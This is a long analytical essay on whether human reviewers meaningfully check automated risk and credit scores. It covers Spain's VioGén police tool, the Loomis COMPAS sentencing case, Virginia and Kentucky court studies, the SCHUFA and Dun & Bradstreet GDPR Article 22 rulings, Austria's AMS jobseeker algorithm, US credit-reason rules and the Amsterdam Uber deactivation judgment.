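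The claim was for what Spanish law calls patrimonial liability. The constitution entitles people to compensation for harm that results from the operation of public services, except in cases of force majeure. The family had to prove that the police assessment had contributed to the death, but not that any officer had been reckless or even careless. This test is much easier to meet than the one Porcha Woodruff failed to meet in her case against the Detroit officer, and the ministry pays the compensation rather than the officer.

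Magro Servet, a Supreme Court judge, quotes at length from the ruling, which held that the risk estimate itself was inadequate. The court found enough to justify more protection in the woman's complaint, her statement to the judge and a report from the municipal equality office, which supports women in her position. At the very least, it held, the police should have followed the case up themselves instead of leaving that to the equality office. The court found no breach of procedure, because it accepted that officers had completed the assessment and given the woman the required information. It also did not fault the refusal of the protection order, since the family had not claimed for it and Spanish law has a separate procedure for judicial errors.

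The court took the details from a dissenting opinion at the Council of State, the government's advisory body, whose majority had recommended rejecting the claim. The dissent pointed to a medical report of bruising and swelling on the woman's face and scratches on her neck, while no one had recorded any injury to her husband. His mother had witnessed the attack. An earlier complaint about threats with a knife had been withdrawn, and the woman said he had forced her to have sex. The officers had apparently not looked for other witnesses or checked his record in the Dominican Republic, where, she said, he had tried to kill his first wife.

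More evidence came after the first assessment. On 22 September the husband walked into the equality office during the woman's interview, and staff recorded that she turned pale, trembled and wet herself. The office and the Guardia Civil were in contact on 10 October, six days before her death, but the police did not change the risk level.

The liability therefore rested on two failures by the officers, who accepted a risk level that the available evidence contradicted and did not revise it as more evidence arrived. The court's reasoning does not depend on any fault in the formula or its weights. Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* is therefore misleading when it describes the case as one about a calculation error. Even if the software added up the answers correctly, the officers had the power to raise the result, and the court said that the police response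 must go beyond collecting automated data. The checks that the officers failed to make were central to this case, whereas those the officer never made in Woodruff's case were legally irrelevant.

The court awarded €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each son. The total was €180,000, and the family had asked for about €376,000. In setting the sum, the court considered that the police had caused the death only indirectly. It also acknowledged that even a higher level of protection might not have prevented the killing.

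The dissent treated the killing as sufficient proof that the assessment had been wrong. This argument deserves less weight than its others, because even a perfectly calibrated system will give low scores to some women who are later killed. A court that relied on the outcome alone would make the state liable for every such killing, however carefully officers had reviewed the score. The better evidence against the officers is what they knew, or could easily have found out, before the death.

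### What Spain has changed

The ministry introduced VioGén 2 in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The protocol abolished the *no apreciado* level, so the lowest level is now "low", according to a summary by the trade union CCOO. *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*, an article in El Periódico de Ceuta, reports that the ministry also revised the algorithms and that police were following 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3% more than a year earlier.

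Abolishing the level removes a label that officers could easily read as "safe", but it does not give them more time or more reason to question a low score. Madrid's regional government said in 2026 that three of the last four women allegedly killed there by partners or former partners since October 2025 had been at the low level, and it asked for a review of the questionnaires. Four deaths are too few to judge the new formula, but a mistaken low score remains possible under it.

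### Loomis and the judge as reviewer

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the state's Department of Corrections prepared a report on him that included a risk assessment from COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis was rated high on all three.

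The report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis received six years in prison and five years under supervision.

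Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information and as an individual. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not examine how COMPAS weighed the facts, and the score described a group of similar offenders rather than him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers used in the assessment, such as his number of arrests, and could argue that the result was wrong. It also held that the sentence was still individual as long as the judge weighed the score with other factors and was free to disagree with it.

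The court then limited how judges may use the score. They may use it, for example, to help choose the conditions of probation or find low-risk offenders who do not need prison. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

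That distinction is hard to apply to Loomis's own sentence. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely outside prison, and if the answer is no, the offender goes to prison. The score has then influenced a decision that it is not allowed to determine, and only the judge can know how much.

The Supreme Court accepted the judge's own account. At a later hearing, he had said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, which had only reinforced his view. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. The court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight".

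A judge may sincerely believe this and still be wrong, because people are bad at working out how they would have decided without information they have already seen. The other factors in Loomis's case were also less independent of the score than they appear. COMPAS bases its scores largely on criminal history, which the judge also cited separately, so when he said that the score supported his assessment, he was partly counting the same arrests twice. The lineup in Woodruff's case was similarly less independent than it appeared.

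### Why a warning may not help

Under *Loomis*, any sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment must list the limits on its use and give judges five warnings. The first two are that Northpointe has not disclosed how COMPAS weighs the factors, and that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals. The third is that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The fourth is that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample and, at the time of the ruling, nobody had tested it on Wisconsin's population. The fifth is that COMPAS was designed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

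A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), objected that a judge cannot learn from these warnings how far to discount a score. The warnings mention "questions" about minority offenders without naming the studies or describing their results. One analysis, by the news organisation ProPublica, had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding. A judge who reads only the warning could reasonably ignore the score, give it slightly less weight or carry on as before.

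A judge who sees only a score of eight out of ten and a note that the tool has critics cannot work out how much a high score should change the estimate that a defendant will reoffend, or whether most people with a high score do reoffend. Suppose, for example, that 30 of every 100 defendants in a court reoffend within three years, and that 40 of every 100 with a high score do. A judge who knew both numbers could see that a high score adds ten percentage points to the estimate and that most people who receive one do not reoffend.

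The comment also argued that more scepticism was unlikely to change decisions. Judges work in a system that encourages them to use the tools, and people tend to give apparently expert numbers more weight than other evidence. They may also "anchor" on a number, keeping their estimates close to it even when they know it is weak evidence. The comment favoured stricter remedies, such as excluding tools with secret methods or restricting their use until researchers had studied them further.

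Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in *Loomis* but wanted sentencing judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. An appeal court could then review that reasoning instead of trusting a general statement that the score made no difference. But judges would need better information to write such an explanation. Abrahamson admitted that her own court had struggled to understand COMPAS, and it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool.

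### How judges used scores in Virginia and Kentucky

The *Loomis* rule assumes that judges can consider a score without letting it decide the case. Interview and observational studies suggest that judges differ in how they treat scores. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), people who work in the courts have mixed opinions of the scores, and some use them much more than others. Two studies of large sets of court records measured how the scores affected decisions.

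In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a risk score that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment. Defendants just below and just above the cutoff were nearly identical, so any jump in sentences at the cutoff was probably due to the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

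A separate Virginia score for sex offenders worked in the other direction, since a high score raised the maximum sentence the guidelines recommended. Offenders just above a cutoff received sentences 34% longer than those just below it. Virginia intended this effect, whereas Wisconsin forbids judges to use the score to decide how severe a sentence should be. But the judge in each Virginia case could probably have cited the crime and the defendant's record as independent reasons for the sentence. The researchers could detect the score's influence only by comparing many similar cases, which an appeal court reviewing one sentence cannot do.

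The Virginia judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. Fewer than half of the nonviolent defendants it recommended for an alternative punishment received one. Judges were also systematically lenient with young defendants, whose age gave them high risk scores. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but full compliance with its recommendations would have raised it by 15. Many judges regard young people as less blameworthy, which is a legitimate reason to depart from a score that measures only risk.

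Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had most influence, the gap between black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that review is good. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, twice the rate at which Spanish officers change VioGén's level, but neither percentage shows whether the reviewers disagreed in the right cases.

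Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the Virginia scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time. In the version published five years later (2024), they again found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Even under ideal conditions, the predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although the score could still sort many defendants into higher- and lower-risk groups.

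Kentucky judges had been receiving risk predictions for years when the state added recommendations in June 2011, advising them not to require money bail if a defendant's predicted risk was low or moderate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. She compared decisions before and after June 2011 for defendants with low or moderate scores. Her control group was defendants with high scores, for whom judges received no such recommendation.

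Judges decided not to require money about 50% more often for the low and moderate groups. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk scores, so some of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no recorded risk factors, whose low risk would have been clear to judges without a score.

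Albright's explanation is that when a judge releases someone on official advice and that person commits a crime, the designer of the advice shares the blame. Judges in Virginia similarly told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have.

If this explanation is right, the *Loomis* warnings address only part of the problem. They are about accuracy, but a judge who doubts a high score may still hesitate to release the defendant, because the score will be in the file if something goes wrong. This is an inference, since neither study tested the Wisconsin warnings and Albright measured only recommendations to be lenient. It suggests that a rule about how much weight to give a score will have limited effect if judges still expect to be blamed for ignoring the score.

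### Trusting a "safe" score and a "dangerous" one

When police wrongly trust a low score, the person they fail to protect may be injured or killed. This harm is visible. The family in the Spanish case could point to a death, obtain the police file and show what the officers had overlooked. The ministry can count such deaths and compare them with the scores.

When a judge wrongly trusts a high score, a defendant loses months or years of freedom, and the mistake usually stays hidden because nobody can see how he would have behaved on probation. His later conduct can't prove the score was wrong, since prison or age may have changed him. In Wisconsin, he must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and the judge can answer that the sentence would have been the same anyway.

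This difference gives reviewers a reason to treat the two kinds of score differently. A judge may have to publicly justify releasing a high-risk defendant, but seldom imprisoning a harmless one. Police face similar pressure to raise a low VioGén score after a widely reported killing, and the system doesn't let them lower scores. The restriction makes sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is much worse than protecting one who is not. But if officers raised most scores as a precaution, they would have less time for the women at greatest risk.

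## Credit scores that settle the loan decision: the SCHUFA judgment

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis saw a risk score and decided the sentence himself. In consumer credit, one company, a credit agency, usually calculates the score, and another, the lender, accepts or refuses the applicant. This division was an obstacle for OQ when she tried to find out why her lender had refused her a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a credit agency.

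She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score and the deletion of entries she thought were wrong, but she did not sue the lender. SCHUFA gave her only a broad outline of its method, so in October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hessen. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and she challenged that decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 the judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

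On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the judgment as the court's first on the scope of that article. The judgment affects many people, because SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million, nearly all adults in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations.

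### The gap between the agency and the lender

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. A lender can argue that one of its employees signed the refusal. If a court accepted both arguments, nobody would have made an automated decision, even though an automated score had settled the outcome.

The applicant would then lose her right to an explanation. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would not owe her that information, because it had not made the decision. Even if the lender admitted to an automated decision, it could not supply the information, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by splitting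 the process between them.

### How a score becomes a decision

The court found that a credit score could meet each of the conditions in Article 22.

The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The processing was solely automated because software produced the score. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* adds that, in the Wiesbaden court's view, this happened even where the loan otherwise looked worthwhile.

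The lender's reliance therefore bears on the effect of the score, while the requirement of sole automation applies to SCHUFA's calculation, in which no human takes part. A loan officer's review of the file matters only if it makes the score less decisive. If she reads every page but still refuses the loan whenever the score is low, the score may remain an automated decision.

It also follows that the legal status of an agency's score depends on how its customers use it. The same SCHUFA score could be an automated decision at one bank and mere information at another.

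An automated decision of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, such as authorisation by national law. German law already had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, as the law firm Michalsons notes. Two years later, the Wiesbaden court had still not given its final judgment, according to PayTechLaw.

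### Two banks and one cutoff

The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Following the score in "almost all cases" was enough, but the court did not set that as the minimum.

Suppose 1,000 people with scores below a cutoff apply to each of two banks. Bank A refuses 980 of them and Bank B refuses 600. Bank A resembles the lenders the Wiesbaden court described. Bank B lent to 400 people despite their scores, which suggests that a low score there counts against applicants but doesn't decide the outcome.

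More facts could reverse that impression. Suppose Bank A's staff check income before they see the score, and 950 of the 1,000 applicants earn too little to make the repayments. The bank would have refused those 950 anyway, and it refused 30 of the other 50, so the score changed at most 30 decisions. Now suppose Bank B refuses 10% of applicants just above the cutoff and 60% of those just below it, although both groups have nearly identical incomes and debts. Falling below the cutoff adds 50 percentage points to the chance of refusal, so the score settles about half of the applications near it. On these figures, the bank with the lower refusal rate relies on the score far more.

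Stevenson and Doleac made this comparison for Virginia's sentencing scores. A court with access to a lender's records could ask an expert to repeat it.

It would also matter how Bank B's 400 successful applicants got their loans. If officers read their payslips and judged that they could repay, people made the decisions. If the software approved everyone who already had an account at the bank, the 60% rate reflects a second automatic rule and no human judgment. The bank's credit policy may show whether an officer needs a manager's signature to approve a low-scoring applicant but not to refuse one. Refusal letters may give the score as the reason, and computer logs may show whether officers opened the rest of the file before refusing. An applicant has little of this evidence beyond her own refusal letter.

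### What an explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began with a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator turned down a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as insufficient in an automated assessment. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal made no sense to her. An administrative court in Vienna considered that she should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula and the values the agency had assigned to her, according to the Swiss banking law site cdbf.ch.

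On 27 February 2025 the EU court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy that duty. The judgment suggests that the company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

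An equation with forty variables would not help an applicant whose score counted a debt she had already paid. If the agency told her that the debt had lowered her score by 12 points, and that she would have passed the cutoff without it, she could send the receipt. A loan officer who saw the same information would know to check for a receipt, which an officer who sees only "decline" has no reason to do.

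An agency can no longer refuse an explanation just by citing trade secrecy. If it believes that the explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. But as vzbv points out, the judgment does not list what an explanation has to include, so applicants and agencies can still dispute that.

### Who has to prove that the score decided

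The applicant has this right only if there was an automated decision, so she must first establish that the lender drew strongly on the score. German courts have disagreed about how she can do that.

Several trial courts made it fairly easy for claimants to establish that a score had decisive influence. According to PayTechLaw, the regional court in Leipzig held in 2024 that an abstract risk of such influence was enough. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores is decisively influenced by them, and left it to SCHUFA to prove otherwise. It awarded the claimant €3,000. A court in Bamberg awarded €1,000 after seeing letters from banks. SCHUFA said it would appeal against all three rulings.

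Appeal courts demanded more from claimants. In OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich held that a claimant seeking an injunction must show that a particular decision about him rested at least decisively on the score. The most detailed reasoning is in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an order in which the Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg) said it intended to dismiss a man's appeal.

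A credit agency had told three banks that the man was a "very critical risk" and put the probability that he would meet his obligations below 4%. He argued that everyone knows people with such scores do not get credit. He also produced an email in which a bank refused him an overdraft and cited the agency's data. The court answered that the agency had reported two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, either of which could explain the refusal without any score. Another bank had refused him a mortgage after receiving the register entries but no score. The head of the agency had said in an interview that people with scores of 85 or more would find companies willing to deal with them. The court accepted this but would not infer that people with lower scores would find none.

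The court was right to separate the score from the facts behind it. A man with two recent defaults might fail any sensible credit check, and his low score would then reflect the defaults rather than cause the refusal. The court's argument about income is weaker. It reasoned that income and assets must matter more to lenders than the score, and that lenders have to obtain this information themselves because the agency does not hold it. But a lender's need, or even its legal duty, to consider income does not prove that anyone considered it in this case, which is the fact in dispute whenever a claimant alleges rubber-stamping.

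The Nuremberg order also sets a modest standard for human review. The reviewer must have the necessary information and competence, take real responsibility for the decision and be able to depart from the automated result. Merely adopting the recommendation is not enough. But the court considered it enough for the reviewer to pick out implausible results and let the others through. A loan officer could meet this standard by scanning a list of refusals for odd results. She would probably miss the paid debt, because a refusal based on an unpaid debt looks plausible.

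The court also did not require the agency to explain how its customers use the scores, because the agency knows no more about that than the applicant does. The court pointed out that Article 22 also binds the lender, so an applicant could bring a claim against the lender, which has the records. But PayTechLaw found that German claimants had so far sued only SCHUFA. In Austria, a complainant represented by the privacy organisation noyb named both a credit agency and an energy supplier, according to a decision of the country's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

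Austria's highest administrative court has sided with the stricter view (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and the data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score. A lower court upheld the order after finding that a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The agency objected that it should not owe an explanation just because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. On 11 June 2026 the higher court agreed and overturned the ruling, because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about the man, or what effect it had on him.

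Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) took up the question on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA. The agency had already given the claimants their scores, the corresponding repayment probabilities and the types of data used, but they wanted to see the scoring method (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). The BGH set aside the earlier judgments, at least in part, and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the test as whether the company's decision about the contract depended decisively on the score.

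*SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that SCHUFA does not have to disclose more for now, but that the BGH strengthened consumers' position on proof. How much that helps them will depend on what the Dresden court accepts as evidence. The "draws strongly" test will protect few applicants if they must prove what happened inside a bank without access to its files.

### A German law to permit scoring

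Legislators could make much of this dispute unnecessary, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The German government proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act to give credit scoring a clear legal basis. According to vzbv, parliament stopped work on it when the governing coalition collapsed. The proposal returned as a draft amendment to a consumer credit bill, on which a parliamentary committee reported in April 2026 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

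Bitkom (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, welcomes the aim of legal certainty but argues that the draft does not achieve it. It objects in particular to a complete ban on using address data.

A law of this kind would change the purpose of human review. A lender could base the decision on the score alone without breaching Article 22, if the usual safeguards applied, including human intervention on request. Review would come after a complaint instead of before every refusal. Checking might improve, since an officer who handles twenty disputed refusals a week can read each file, but applicants who never complain would not benefit.

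### The Austrian jobseeker score

The Austrian employment service, AMS, calculated its own score and employed the people who used it. Its system, AMAS, estimated a jobseeker's chance of finding work from nine types of data, including age, gender, education, health and the regional labour market, and placed the person in a high, medium or low group. People in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

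AMS advisers had the final say on the group, but the data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. It argued that AMS's internal guidelines were not binding and that an adviser might sometimes rely on the score alone (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). A federal court overturned the ban that December. Three years later, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the highest administrative court sent the case back for reconsideration. It applied the SCHUFA reasoning to a single organisation that both produces the score and uses it. Under that reasoning, a score can be an automated decision if it decisively guides what happens next, even when a person formally makes the final choice.

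On 1 September 2025 the federal court ruled for AMS again. It found that the advisers' role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive", in PPC Land's translation. Advisers had to interview each jobseeker before the assessment, could see why the system had chosen a group, and could ask a colleague to check a doubtful result. They were authorised, and sometimes required, to change the result, and the software could not overwrite their correction. According to NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), advisers were told in training that the score was a second opinion and left out important matters, such as motivation, debt and housing, that they could learn about only by meeting the person.

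These arrangements address several weaknesses in the other cases. Spanish police officers could raise a VioGén score but not lower it, whereas AMS advisers could correct theirs in either direction. The mandatory interview gave advisers information the model did not have, so their agreement with the score could reflect their own judgment. AMS also planned to monitor how often advisers changed the result and to step in if they accepted it routinely.

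There is less evidence of how advisers would behave in practice. The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. The court replied that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. That reasoning relies heavily on the design of the process. If advisers had usually agreed with the score after the system was fully introduced, that might have changed the assessment, but AMS had run the system only as a voluntary pilot and suspended it at the start of 2021.

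Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still seek an extraordinary one. The victory came too late for AMS, which had already had to delete the data. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the project is over. The ruling therefore offers other organisations a model of acceptable review that nobody has tested at full scale.

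### Reasons without review in US credit law

US federal credit law does not require human review of loan decisions. A lender may let software refuse every application, provided that it does not discriminate unlawfully and gives accurate reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age or national origin, and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. It must name the main factors it actually considered or scored, such as too many recent missed payments.

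Under another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that has used a credit agency's report must tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA similarly told OQ that it had not made the decision. But in the United States the lender must give the applicant reasons in any case, and she does not first have to prove how strongly it relied on the score.

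The official commentary on Regulation B also covers refusals that combine a score with human judgment. If a score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan after her own assessment, the stated reasons must reflect both stages. A lender that rubber-stamps a refusal based on the score alone, then cites the officer's view of the applicant's income, has given an inaccurate reason and can be in breach. It would meet this duty by saying that it relied on the score and correctly naming the factors behind it, even if no one reviewed the file.

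The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by arguing that its model is too complicated to explain. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form if it does not match the real one. Both circulars interpret existing duties, so lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons under the Act and Regulation B if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

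States can also bring cases. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI models in its lending decisions. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which could count against people who had always paid their own debts. Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. The attorney general objected to that rule because of the people it excluded, and a loan officer applying it by hand would have produced the same discrimination.

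## Drivers dismissed after a fraud alert: the Uber judgment in Amsterdam

Uber, which has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, argued that employees, not software, decided to dismiss drivers suspected of fraud. If that was right, Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply, and the drivers had no right to learn how the software had singled them out. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's account for three of the four drivers in the case (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796).

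### From an alert to a closed account

Uber's ERAF software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary on the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that an alert was only the first step and that two members of its operational risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to examine facts and circumstances beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. They could close an account only if both agreed.

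Requiring two people to agree can protect drivers, but only if the two work separately. If each reviewer, working alone, would clear half of the innocent drivers whom the software flags, only a quarter of those drivers would lose their accounts. If the second reviewer always follows the first one's answer, half would lose them. There is the same doubt about whether the two officials who confirmed the face match in Porcha Woodruff's case worked separately.

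Uber messaged each of the four drivers that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. In three of the messages, it did not say what the driver had done.

### Opposite rulings within fifteen days

The Amsterdam District Court had ruled on Uber's deactivations twice in early 2021. The earlier case, brought by six other drivers, ended in a default judgment on 24 February because Uber did not appear in court, as ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports. The court declared that Uber had dismissed the six by solely automated means, annulled the decisions and gave Uber a week to reactivate the accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber fairly described the judgment as "automatic and not considered", since a court that hears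 only one side normally grants the claim without testing the facts.

On 11 March the same court ruled on the four drivers whose case later went to appeal. This time Uber described its risk team, and the judge found "meaningful human intervention". Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that the drivers had not contested Uber's description, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven. Two of the drivers still won access to the personal data behind the decisions, because Uber had not told them what they had allegedly done (summarised in WageIndicator's *March 2021*).

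The court first found that Uber's dismissals were solely automated and, fifteen days later, that they were not. In each case one side had left the other's account unanswered, so neither ruling is good evidence of how the risk team worked. Gellert and colleagues nevertheless considered the March case "clear-cut", because a whole team had taken the decisions. The appeal showed that having a team does not settle whether decisions are solely automated.

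### What Uber could not show

On appeal, the drivers argued that there had been no meaningful human intervention and that Uber had never let them give their side. The court held that Uber had not shown the risk team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). Worker Info Exchange campaigns for workers' access to their data and had backed the drivers' case.

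Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about these three drivers. The protocols described what reviewers were supposed to examine, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did examine. Uber also did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. Their knowledge matters because a reviewer who does not know how a road closure or a lost satellite signal appears in the trip data cannot tell an honest detour from a fraudulent one.

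The court also saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers before the final decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber could not supply examples or figures from other cases either. The court wanted to know how often the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Even a rough number of accounts Uber had reopened would have helped by showing that reviewers could change the result.

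The court found that Uber had failed to prove a real review of the files, which leaves open the possibility that one took place. The drivers' union blurred this difference when it later wrote that the court had found the review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act".

### The driver who had been interviewed

The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court considered that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

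An interview helps a company show that a person was involved in the decision, because software that only scans trip data cannot hold one. It also gives the reviewer information that the software does not have, as the Austrian employment service's interviews with jobseekers do. A driver flagged for a long detour might say that the police had closed a bridge, and the reviewer can check.

The driver who lost on human intervention also had no right to an explanation of the software, because the court limited that right to solely automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note. The drivers whom nobody had contacted could therefore demand more information about the algorithm than the one Uber had spoken to. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person finally makes, and that the people affected then have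 just as much interest in understanding the algorithm. He prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020.

His objection is strong when the reviewer relies on the alert. A driver who does not know why the software suspected fraud can only guess what to say in the interview, and general denials give the reviewer little reason to overrule the alert.

### Who had to prove that a human decided

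In a Dutch civil case, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. Under that rule, the drivers had to prove that no human had really decided, although Uber held the records of what the risk team did. The unions had complained after the March 2021 ruling that it placed too much of the burden on workers. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Dutch law blog, raise the question of whether a companion ruling against Uber, issued on the same day, had partly reversed the burden of proof.

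The court could have reached its result without reversing the burden of proof. Once the drivers denied that anyone had properly reviewed their cases, Uber had to respond with details that only it had, and it gave too few. In practice, this affects a company in much the same way as a reversed burden, since it will probably lose if it cannot produce a record of its reviews.

The Nuremberg appeal court left the burden of proof on the applicant, but he had sued a credit agency, not the banks that held the files. The Uber drivers sued the company that employed the reviewers, so it was reasonable to hold the missing evidence against Uber.

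### The case for Uber's reviewers

Uber maintained after the appeal that human teams had reviewed the flagged accounts, and there is some reason to believe it employed people to do this. An undated Uber job advertisement for a *Risk and Compliance Specialist* in Krakow, where the risk team was based, lists manual case-by-case account reviews as 90% of the workload. The advertisement was not evidence in the case, and it does not show how long a review takes or how often a reviewer clears the driver.

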